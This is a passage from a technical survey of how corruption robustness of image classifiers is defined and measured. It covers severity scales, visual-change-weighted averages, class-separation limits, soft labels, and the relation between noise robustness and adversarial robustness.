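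The levels are also unevenly spaced. For spatter, which imitates splashes on the lens, PSNR falls by 13.9 decibels from level 1 to level 2 but by only 2.3 from level 2 to level 3. Sometimes a higher level is weaker than a lower one. The LPIPS values for elastic transformation are 0.42, 0.51, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.40 for levels 1 to 5, so level 5 changes the images slightly less than level 1. Becker and colleagues observe that some lower levels of this corruption can displace the picture further than higher ones. For glass blur, level 3 is stronger than level 4 by PSNR but weaker by LPIPS.

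Some PSNR values suggest errors in the software. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise, have a PSNR of 50 decibels at every level, which here means little or no measurable change. JPEG compression in the same set has a PSNR of 4.9 decibels at its mildest level, compared with 28.1 in the ImageNet-C style. Readers could not see these possible errors if a benchmark reported only the level numbers.

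Becker and colleagues present this as a way to describe existing severity levels, not as a new scale, and warn that none of the three measures predicts how hard an image is for a model. They tested object detection, so the performance drops they report may not carry over to classification. The image measurements don't depend on the detector, but they require an undamaged original, which a photograph taken in real fog doesn't have.

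### Levels based on difficulty

Designers can also choose settings by their effect on people or models. Most of the distortions in *DistortBench* come from KADID-10k, an image-quality dataset with five levels meant to be equally far apart in perceived quality. People's average ratings fell in nearly equal steps, from 4.08 at level 1 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01 at the higher levels. But for three of the 25 distortion types, the average rating rose at some point as the level increased. The image-quality distortions that Becker and colleagues measured also derive from KADID-10k, and five of them hardly changed the images. Ratings of one set of images therefore do not guarantee that another program will produce the same damage at the same level numbers.

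For LAION-C, Li and colleagues tuned the strongest level until either people or a ViT-B, a standard vision network, scored no better than chance. *RDumb* (2023) introduces a benchmark that gradually replaces one corruption with another in severity steps of 0.25. The benchmark uses the path along which a trained ResNet-50's average accuracy is close to one of three targets. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives these targets as 0%, 20% and 40%.

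Levels of this kind control difficulty for the viewer or model used to set them, but they may be easier or harder for another model. *RDumb* fixes the average accuracy of its ResNet-50 in advance, so that average doesn't measure the model's robustness. Finer steps don't solve the problem of units either, since a quarter of a level is still a parameter setting.

*VLM-RobustBench* concludes that a corruption's visual severity is a poor predictor of its difficulty for a model. On one test, strong darkening lowered the accuracy of nine vision-language models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The benchmark again sets severity levels separately for each corruption type, so the comparison does not show how the models would perform after equal amounts of measured change.

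Corruptions that change an image by similar amounts may not be equally difficult for a model. In Becker and colleagues' data, Gaussian noise and shot noise have almost the same PSNR at level 3 (15.8 and 15.6 decibels). According to *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly harms CLIP's performance from level 3, but shot noise does so only from level 4. The two results come from different photographs, but they are a reason not to treat PSNR as a measure of difficulty.

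### Averaging over visual change

Shen and colleagues replace the numbered levels with visual change, Hu and colleagues' score from 0 to 1 based on visual information fidelity (VIF).

Let $v$ be the visual change and $\gamma$ a property that the classifier should have, such as giving the right label. Visually-continuous corruption robustness is the average probability of $\gamma$ when every value of $v$ counts equally:

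$$\mathcal{R}_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)}\big[P(\gamma \mid v)\big] = \int_0^1 s_\gamma(v)\,dv$$

The curve $s_\gamma(v)$ gives the probability that property $\gamma$ holds at each amount of visual change $v$, and the score is the area under the curve. Shen and colleagues use two properties. Accuracy requires $f(x') = y$, where $x'$ is the corrupted image. Prediction consistency, their name for prediction constancy, requires $f(x') = f(x)$.

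To estimate the curve, Shen and colleagues draw an image and a corruption setting at random, apply the corruption and calculate $v$. After many draws, they sort the results into narrow intervals of $v$ and find the share of correct or consistent answers in each. They then fit a smooth curve that cannot rise as $v$ increases and calculate the area under it. Estimates are more precise for intervals with more images, but those intervals get no extra weight.

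The assumption that performance never rises as severity increases is often reasonable for averages. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, average degradation increased with severity for all 23 corruptions. *CrowdCC* also notes that individual images and models need not follow this pattern. If a model's performance did recover at higher severity, the fitted curve would hide it.

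Sorting images by visual change can also alter the mix of images at each point on the curve. Suppose half the images are plain and half are finely textured. A corruption spreads the plain images evenly over visual changes from 0 to 0.5, and the textured ones from 0 to 1. A classifier correctly labels 90% of the plain images and 60% of the textured ones, and the corruption changes none of its answers. Below 0.5, two thirds of the images are plain, so accuracy is 80%. Above 0.5, all of them are textured, so accuracy is 60%. The average over $v$ is 70%, although the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is 75% both before and after corruption. Testing every image at every value of $v$ would prevent this, provided the corruption can change every image enough to reach those values.

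### What ImageNet-C leaves out

Shen and colleagues studied 14 corruptions, nine of which also appear in ImageNet-C or its extra set. For these nine, they divided the range of visual change into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
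| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

The five levels of ImageNet-C therefore cover between a third and three fifths of the range. Shen and colleagues' own images miss much of the range for shot and impulse noise, because few of their random settings produce small visual changes. In the missing part, the fitted curve interpolates between the known accuracy on clean images and the results under stronger noise.

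The gaps in ImageNet-C can affect how networks rank. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. A ResNet-50 called SIN is more accurate than a related network, SIN_IN_IN, on the images ImageNet-C does include, but less accurate on average over the whole range. This coverage would be a fault in a test of the full range, but not in a test for a camera whose images only ever suffer moderate damage.

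### Comparing the curves of people and models

The 7,718 participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. For every corruption, their performance fell slowly up to some turning point and then much faster.

Let $s_h$ be the curve for people and $s_m$ the curve for a model. The two indices introduced earlier are

$$\text{HMRI} = 1-\frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\,s_h-s_m)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h\,dv}, \qquad \text{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\,s_m-s_h)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_m\,dv}$$

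The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how much of people's performance the model matches, and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how much of the model's performance exceeds people's.

Suppose people are always right up to $v = 0.8$, after which their accuracy falls in a straight line to 0 at $v = 1$. A model's accuracy is $1 - v$. The area under the human curve is a rectangle of 0.8 plus a triangle of 0.1, or 0.9. The model's area is 0.5, and it is never more accurate than people. Then

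$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{0.9-0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56, \qquad \text{MRSI} = 0$$

Averaging only up to $v = 0.8$, the range where people's accuracy is unaffected, raises the model's score from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing any of its answers. People average 1 over this range, so HMRI also becomes 0.6.

The published results for a standard ResNet-50 show similar gaps. People's averages in this table follow from the other three figures.

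| Corruption | ResNet-50, average accuracy | People, average accuracy | HMRI | MRSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 53.2% | 84% | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| Glass blur | 46.8% | 82% | 0.569 | 0.003 |
| Frost | 42.9% | 81% | 0.521 | 0.011 |

People's accuracy averages well below 100% because the range includes images with almost no visible information left. A model that averages 84% under median blur would therefore match human performance.

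Models did better on consistency than on accuracy, and under Gaussian noise three of the 21 matched or exceeded people over the whole range. But the consistency comparison favours the models. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so the labels before and after corruption came from different people, who can disagree even about clean images. A model gives the same image the same label every time, so its consistency starts at 1.

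The experiment also shows that corruptions with equal visual change can differ in difficulty for a network. People's curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise did not differ significantly, but most models performed better under uniform than under Gaussian noise once visual change exceeded 0.8.

### What remains arbitrary

Shen and colleagues prefer VIF to learned measures such as LPIPS because its mathematical definition makes clear which corruptions it suits, while the scope of a learned measure may depend on its training data. They leave other measures to future work. The choice of measure can change a model's score even if both measures rank the images in the same order. For example, replacing $v$ with $v^2$ and again weighting all values equally would lower the score of the model with accuracy $1-v$ from 0.5 to 0.33, and its HMRI from 0.56 to 0.41.

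Weighting all values of $v$ equally is another choice, separate from the likelihood of each corruption type. Shen and colleagues allow other distributions, such as one that favours heavy snow for a system in the Arctic. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) tests such a change on time-series forecasting models by replacing a uniform distribution of severity with one that favours mild faults, which lowers the mean severity from 1/2 to 1/3. Neither distribution estimates how often each severity occurs in use, but one based on records of a system's faults could.

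These choices can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a gradual model has accuracy $1-v$, while an abrupt model is always right up to $v = 0.5$ and always wrong beyond it.

| | Gradual model | Abrupt model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights from 0 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| More weight on mild corruption, density $2(1-v)$ | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Equal weights for $v^2$ | 0.33 | 0.25 |

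Geometric corruptions are excluded because visual change is a poor measure of their severity. This is a serious omission for some models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, geometric distortion and resizing caused the largest losses, up to 34 percentage points.

The severity of a geometric change could be measured by how noticeable it is to people. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) uses RAID, a dataset that records how strongly people perceive affine transformations, such as shifts and rotations, of increasing size. Such a scale would not measure how much visual information is lost, because a rotation can be obvious without hiding any of the object.

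### One average or the whole curve

The gradual and abrupt models both average 0.5, but a user would have good reason to prefer one over the other. The abrupt model makes no mistakes under mild corruption but is useless beyond $v = 0.5$, where the gradual model still gets some images right. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for finding causal relations in time series, makes the same point about curves that cross, and adds that measuring at only five intensities can miss how the curves behave in between.

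Plotting accuracy against measured change also corrects for unevenly spaced severity levels. Suppose five levels have visual changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the gradual model's accuracies on them are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 10%. The plain average is 62%. If we join the points with straight lines, the average height of the curve between 0.1 and 0.9 is 50%, because the four mild levels together no longer count four times as much as the strong one.

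*ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detection, calculates an area in this way and divides it by performance on unaltered images, so a result of 1 means no loss on average. For classifiers, dividing by clean performance would reintroduce the weakness of the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) argue for reporting accuracy at several severities instead of a single average. They used an image generator to create pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with gradually increasing changes. Six of their 14 changes are weather or airborne dust and smog, and eight are styles such as cartoon or painting, which go beyond corruption in the usual sense. In tests of more than 40 classifiers, rankings sometimes changed with severity. For example, under the painting style, a vision transformer did better than the comparison models at low severity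 but worse at high severity.

Dünkel and colleagues use a continuous severity scale, but it measures the strength of an adjustment inside the image generator rather than visible change. Snow at 1.5 and fog at 1.5 may therefore differ in how much they visibly change an image. The published images use five strengths plus the unaltered version. Generated images can also lose the object. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out such images automatically, but a user study found that about 1% of the remaining ones still did not show the intended class.

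An image's failure point is the lowest severity at which the classifier mislabels it. Under snow, failures built up gradually, while under the cartoon style most occurred around a strength of 1.5. One proposed explanation is that classifiers may have started to answer "comic book", an ImageNet class.

If every image appears at every severity from 0 to 1, and the classifier stays wrong on an image after its first mistake, then accuracy at $v$ is the share of images with a failure point above $v$. The average accuracy, which is the area under the curve, then equals the average failure point. This average is 0.5 for both the abrupt model, where every failure point is 0.5, and the gradual model, where failure points are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

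A user who needs a minimum accuracy can find the severity at which the curve drops below it. If the minimum is 80%, the gradual model fails beyond $v = 0.2$ and the abrupt model beyond $v = 0.5$. If the minimum is 30%, the gradual model meets it up to $v = 0.7$ and tolerates more corruption than the abrupt model. Because the choice of minimum can reverse the ranking, users should base it on the application and set it before seeing the curves.

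*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) uses a floor that does not depend on the application. The floor is the accuracy a program would get by always naming the most common class. The paper tests medical vision-language models at 15 severities, the last of which blacks out the image. The "breaking threshold" is the first severity at which the share of answers that are both confident and correct falls to the floor or below. With ten equally common classes the floor is 10%, so the threshold detects a collapse in performance but gives little information about whether the model was good enough before that.

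The paper warns that accuracy may rise again after it first crosses the floor, and that crossing the floor doesn't prove that the image no longer contains useful information. The crossing is also hard to locate when the accuracy curve is nearly flat. If accuracy falls steadily by only 10 percentage points over the full severity range, an error of two points in measured accuracy moves the crossing by a fifth of that range.

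## Limits on valid corruptions taken from the data

A severity scale does not determine how severe a corruption can be before a classifier no longer has to keep its answer. Hu and colleagues took that limit from experiments with people, but a labelled dataset also contains some information about it, because it shows how similar two images can be and still belong to different classes.

### Half the distance between classes

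Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, find the closest pair of images with different labels and let random noise move every image by up to half that distance:

$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{1}{2}\,\min_{y_i\neq y_j}\,\text{dist}(x_i,x_j)$$

For their main results they use the $L_\infty$ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value.

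The distance is halved because of a proof by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and keeps the label under any change of size up to $r$. That classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. A changed image is at most $r$ from its original, and therefore from its own class, and at least $2r - r = r$ from every other class, so no other class is closer. Hornischer's impossibility result does not apply because it requires a chain of realistic images from one class to the next, and the gap between the classes rules out such a chain.

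Any accuracy lost to noise within $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is therefore avoidable in principle. Siedel and colleagues express the loss as a share of clean accuracy and call it minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR):

$$\text{MSCR} = \frac{A_{\varepsilon_{\min}} - A}{A}$$

They calculate it as follows:

1. Find the closest pair of images with different labels and halve the distance between them.
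2. Train the classifier and measure its clean accuracy $A$ on the test images.
3. Draw one or more random points within $\varepsilon_{\min}$ of each test image, with all points equally likely. Under the $L_\infty$ distance, this shifts every pixel value by its own random amount between $-\varepsilon_{\min}$ and $+\varepsilon_{\min}$.
4. Measure the accuracy $A_{\varepsilon_{\min}}$ on these noisy copies and calculate the MSCR.
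5. Repeat the training and the sampling many times and average the scores.

Suppose each image is a single brightness value. Three night images have values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three day images have values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The closest pair from different classes is 0.4 and 0.6, so $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.1. Three classifiers label images "day" above different cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | MSCR |
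|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 95.8% | −4.2% |
| 0.62 | 83.3% | 90.0% | +8.0% |

The second classifier gets a quarter of the noisy copies of the 0.4 picture wrong. The third misclassifies the 0.6 picture but gets 40% of that picture's noisy copies right, so noise raises the classifier's accuracy. The third classifier has the highest MSCR of the three, although it is the least accurate both with and without noise.

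The MSCR is the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, minus 1. It also favours the constant classifier, which scores 0 because its accuracy is the same on clean and corrupted images. Siedel and colleagues would interpret this score as meaning that the classifier is as robust as the class separation allows.

### Training with noise and the supposed trade-off

Training methods that make classifiers more robust often lower their clean accuracy, and some researchers have argued that this trade-off is inevitable. Yang and colleagues' proof implies that it is avoidable as long as the changes to the images stay within half the class distance. Siedel and colleagues tested this by adding random noise of different strengths to the training data.

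Their first dataset has 4,674 points in a square, split into two classes, with an $\varepsilon_{\min}$ of 0.004. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and averaged the results over 1,200 runs. Training with noise of up to 0.007 raised clean accuracy from 99.53% to 99.78%, cutting the error by more than half. It also improved the MSCR from −0.13% to −0.06%. The trade-off appeared with stronger training noise, and clean accuracy fell to 97.35% at a noise level of 0.03.

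The second dataset was CIFAR-10, where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.106, or 27 of the 255 steps on the usual pixel scale. The classifiers were wide residual networks, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

| Training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise up to 0.106 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.01 | 91.9% | about 60.7% | −34.0% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% | −26.5% |
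| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The 60.7% follows from the published MSCR. The paper itself prints 67.5% there, apparently copied from the next model.

The small gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not statistically significant, and Siedel and colleagues treat it only as suggestive. The evidence against an inevitable trade-off therefore comes mainly from the experiment with points in a square. A perfect classifier may exist even if no one knows how to train it. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy under noise almost disappeared only for models that had lost at least three percentage points of clean accuracy.

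The problem from the brightness example also appears in the table. The model with the best MSCR is 6.7 points less accurate on clean images than the model trained with noise of 0.07, and 4.1 points less accurate on noisy images.

Clean accuracy was highest with training noise of almost twice $\varepsilon_{\min}$ on the points and about a tenth of $\varepsilon_{\min}$ on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy did not drop suddenly in either experiment once the noise exceeded $\varepsilon_{\min}$. Siedel and colleagues conclude that other noise levels would also work for measuring robustness. They recommend testing with an application's actual corruptions when these are known.

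### Problems with the closest pair

The value of $\varepsilon_{\min}$ depends only on the closest pair of images with different labels. If a dataset contains the same image twice with different labels, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is zero, the test adds no noise, and every classifier has an MSCR of 0. Yang and colleagues found one such pair in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and three in a subset of ImageNet. After they removed three of SVHN's 73,257 images (the pair and one very noisy picture), the smallest distance between its classes was 0.094. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet.

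One could ignore the closest few pairs, but would then have to decide how many. The minimum is also a poor guide to typical images. Siedel and colleagues suspect that most of their points are much further from the other class than $\varepsilon_{\min}$, which would explain why stronger training noise did no harm.

A larger sample can only lower the minimum. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, which form about 1.6 billion pairs from different classes. If one such pair in a billion is closer than some distance, the full dataset will contain one or two of these close pairs on average. A tenth of the images form only 16 million pairs and would most likely contain none. The measured $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is therefore usually larger than the value for the population the images come from, so some of the loss counted as avoidable may be unavoidable.

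Zhao and colleagues, whose reliability estimates also rely on class separation, describe it as a general property of real-world image datasets. Yang and colleagues are more careful, noting that measurements on samples prove only that close pairs from different classes are rare enough to be missing from the test sets, not that the underlying classes are separate.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how severe an ordinary corruption is. Blurring a sharp edge between black and white changes the pixels beside it by up to half the full range, nearly five times CIFAR-10's limit, even if the picture remains clear. Fog can change a dark region by as much. The MSCR therefore excludes many corruptions that a user would call mild. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a related problem, in which an image is closer to an image from another class than to images from its own. For instance,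 two dark photographs of different animals may have more similar pixels than a dark and a bright photograph of the same animal.

Noise may still be a useful stand-in for other corruptions. Siedel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a measure based on Gaussian noise correlated strongly with results on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. They leave it to future research to test whether the MSCR also correlates with those results.

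### A limit that depends on direction

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* argues against using one distance for all images and all kinds of change. Its main example is four altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip, each at an $L_\infty$ distance of 240/255 from the original. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave the rose hip recognisable, but the fourth alteration turns the picture into one of another class. A limit that includes all four would require a classifier to give the wrong answer for the fourth, and a smaller limit would exclude the three harmless ones.

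The paper replaces distance with a threat function, which measures how far a change goes towards altering the correct label. If $\delta$ is the difference between the altered image and the original $x$, the threat is

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u\,\in\,U(x)}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

The set $U(x)$ contains the unsafe directions, in which a large enough step from $x$ would change the correct label. The product $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ measures how far $\delta$ extends in direction $u$, and $g(x,u)$ is the distance in that direction at which the label changes. The classifier must keep its answer if the threat is at most 1.

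Nobody knows exactly where the correct label of a photograph changes, so the paper estimates the point of change from training data. It selects 50 representative images from each class and treats the direction from $x$ to each representative of another class as unsafe. It then sets $g$ to half the distance to that representative. An even blend of $x$ and the representative therefore has a threat of at least 1.

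Suppose an image has two pixels with the values (0.2, 0.2), and the only representative of the other class is (0.8, 0.2). The unsafe direction is an increase in the first pixel, and $g$ is 0.3. Raising the first pixel by 0.4 has a threat of 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, which is over the limit. Raising the second pixel by the same amount has a threat of 0.

The paper proves that if $U$ and $g$ are exact, every change with a threat of at most 1 preserves the correct label. However, some changes with a threat above 1 also preserve it. Suppose the label depends only on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5, and the image is (0.4, 0). Raising the second pixel to 0.9 cannot change the label. But increasing both pixels equally is an unsafe direction. The boundary is about 0.14 away in that direction and the change extends about 0.64 along it, which gives the change a threat of 4.5. Under the definition, a classifier's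 failure on this harmless change would therefore not count against it.

In the main experiment, the paper applied 150 combinations of corruption and severity to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Its unsafe changes were the differences between photographs from different classes, so applying one amounts to replacing one picture with another. Many corruptions had $L_\infty$ distances as large as those of the replacements, so no limit on that distance could separate the two groups. A limit on average threat could separate the replacements from most corruptions, as could a limit on DreamSim, a learned similarity measure that, unlike the threat function, must be trained on human judgements. The strongest weather and digital corruptions exceeded the threat limit of 1, according to the paper because they remove most of the information in the picture.

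This is an easy test, because a complete replacement is much more drastic than adding the few strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. The only evidence that the permitted corruptions preserve the label is a visual inspection of examples. A high threat also does not always mean that information has been lost. If one of the representatives is an almost plain grey picture, fading any photograph from another class halfway to that grey gives a threat of about 1, although people would easily recognise most photographs at half their contrast.

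A near-duplicate with a different label distorts the limit only for images close to it, so it does less harm here than in the MSCR. Gaps in the sample remain a problem because, if no representative lies near an unsafe direction, the estimated threat is too low and the classifier is required to keep a label that is no longer correct.

The threat function can also depend on where in the image the change occurs. In one example, a corruption of the background alone had a threat of 1.4, which fell to 0 when the calculation included only the pixels of the main object. For a corruption of the object itself, the same restriction raised the threat from 0.68 to 1.78.

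### Less confident labels as the correct output

Both approaches draw a sharp line between changes that preserve the label and changes that don't. Fog, however, makes an object gradually harder to identify. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, take this into account in training. When they crop a training picture so that only a share $v$ of it remains visible, they lower the confidence of its label to

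$$p = 1 - (1-p_{\min})(1-v)^k$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the probability of guessing the class by chance, and $k$ is set to 2. With ten classes, the label has a confidence of 77.5% when half the picture is visible, 42.4% when a fifth is visible and 10% when nothing is. The other classes share the rest equally. The curve roughly follows an experiment in which people's accuracy stayed high until about half of an object was hidden, then fell quickly to chance.

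In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other changes, including rotation, contrast and noise. Where possible, they set the confidence to people's accuracy in published vision studies. They also tried simple curves like the one above and the accuracy of a trained network. For rotation, these sources gave clearly different confidences at the same angle.

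The softer labels did not reliably make classifiers more robust. With random cropping on CIFAR-100, they raised accuracy on clean images from 76.6% to 78.0% but lowered average accuracy on corrupted images from 46.1% to 43.5%. With a mixture of 14 types of change, no improvement was larger than the variation between runs. The curve that falls to chance lowered corrupted accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 31.0% to 26.4%. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues suggest that too much uncertainty in the labels keeps a network from learning to ignore the changes.

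These scores count only whether the top answer is right, so they don't test whether a less confident answer is the better one. A definition that did so would compare all of the classifier's probabilities with a target. Let $\hat p_j$ be the probability it gives to class $j$ out of $K$. Let $\pi_{s,j}(y)$ be the target for an image with original label $y$ at severity $s$. The classifier is robust if

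$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big|\hat p_j(c_s(x))-\pi_{s,j}(y)\big|\Big]\le\tau \quad\text{for every } s$$

On clean images, the target assigns 100% to the right label, so a classifier that gives the same output for every image fails unless the tolerance $\tau$ is very large. No cut-off between valid and invalid corruptions is needed, because the target changes with severity.

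Choosing the target confidence is harder. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label 99% confidence on every half-hidden picture. With Liu and colleagues' curve, the target is 77.5%, so the classifier is off by 21.5 percentage points and fails a tolerance of 10, even though it labels every picture correctly. People's average accuracy can also be the wrong target for individual pictures. If people are right 77.5% of the time, they may be certain about some pictures and have to guess on others, and 77.5% would be wrong for both. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such differences between images, classes and datasets.

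A better target would be the actual probability of each class given the corrupted image. For the grey smear that could equally be a 2 or a 3, this is 50% for each. Liu and colleagues' method would give the wrong target here because it shares the remaining probability equally among all other digits. They mention assigning more of it to similar classes as a possible extension.

These probabilities are unknown for real photographs, but one can check a necessary condition. Among corrupted images that a classifier labels with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels should be correct. This condition is not sufficient, because a classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes 10% on every image also meets it. Liu and colleagues report that their method, combined with other random changes in training, more than halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

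## Average case, worst case and the definitions between them

Even with a limit on valid corruptions, a definition has to say whether a classifier must withstand all of them, most of them or enough for a good average. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula averages over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \;\text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

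An attacker adds the change $\delta$ to the pixel values, and the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Researchers usually measure this size by the $L_\infty$ distance or the $L_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

### How the worst case differs from the average

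Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly under 999 of 1,000 permitted changes. The image scores 99.9% when accuracy is averaged over the changes, but zero for adversarial robustness because of the one error.

For ordinary corruptions, "worst case" can mean the one corruption that most reduces accuracy across the whole test set, or the worst corruption for each image, as in adversarial robustness. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly, but fog makes it wrong on 10 of them and noise makes it wrong on 10 others. Its worst-case accuracy is 90% in the first sense and 80% in the second.

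The worst change also depends on the classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is one attack that searches for it, altering the image in small steps that increase the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD brings it back within. PGD therefore tests different classifiers on different altered images, whereas ImageNet-C uses the same images for all.

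An attack can also miss errors, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that computing adversarial robustness exactly requires solving an extremely hard problem for every test image. They knew of only one paper, among the hundreds proposing defences since 2014, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. Average-case robustness is easier to measure because it can be estimated from random samples.

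The size of the permitted changes is a separate choice. One can average over tiny changes or look for the worst of several large ones.

### Why ordinary noise breaks a norm budget

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixel values black or white. A mid-grey value changes by 0.5, about 16 times the $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so a single altered value can exceed the budget.

The $L_2$ distance has the same problem. If noise replaces a value $v$ with 0 or 1 at random, the expected squared change is $(v^2+(1-v)^2)/2$, which is at least 1/4. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so altering 1% of them gives a typical $L_2$ distance of at least $\sqrt{1505/4}\approx 19$. Ford and colleagues searched for adversarial changes up to an $L_2$ distance of 1, which is the distance produced by changing four mid-grey values to 0 or 1.

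As with the rose hip pictures, a larger budget would also permit changes after which the original label no longer applies. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. A budget on the number of altered values would suit salt-and-pepper noise but not fog, which alters almost all of them. Thresholds that depend on the direction of a change avoid some of these problems.

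A classifier can also withstand small changes in a way that does not help with noise. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained to resist small $L_\infty$ changes to MNIST digits. Under pepper noise, which turns pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. The resistant network appears to round pixel values to black or white, which removes small changes but can't restore a white pixel that has turned black.

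### Two properties of the same error set

Ford and colleagues connect the two kinds of robustness through the error set $E$, which contains every possible image that the classifier gets wrong. They assume that corruption doesn't change the correct label. If $p$ is the distribution of clean images and $q$ the distribution of corrupted ones, then

$$\text{corruption robustness} = P_{x\sim q}[x\notin E], \qquad \text{adversarial robustness} = P_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\varepsilon]$$

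where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Corruption robustness depends on how many corrupted images fall in $E$, and adversarial robustness on how close $E$ comes to clean images.

For Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, each determines the other. Suppose $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. A correctly labelled image lies at distance $d$ from the plane, and $u$ is the direction of length 1 that points straight towards it. Gaussian noise $z$ adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise along $u$, written $\langle z,u\rangle$, brings the image closer to the plane. Because $u$ has length 1, this part is also normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The classifier makes a mistake when this part exceeds $d$, so its error rate is

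$$\mu = P\big[\langle z,u\rangle > d\big] = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is −2.33, so for $\sigma = 0.1$ the nearest error is 0.23 away. But the typical $L_2$ length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt n$ for an image with $n$ values.

| Image | Number of values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
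|---|---|---|---|
| Three values | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 224×224 in colour | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

For the largest image, the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly, yet the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Almost all of the random noise lies in directions that don't affect the classification, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.0006, far less than one step on the usual 255-step pixel scale.

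The distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as the error rate falls. It is 0.31 at an error rate of 0.1% and 0.48 at one in a million.

### What the experiments and the inequality add

The boundary of a neural network's error set isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used networks trained normally and networks trained on noisy images. For CIFAR-10, they also used an adversarially trained network, which learns from images containing the worst changes an attack can find. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error.

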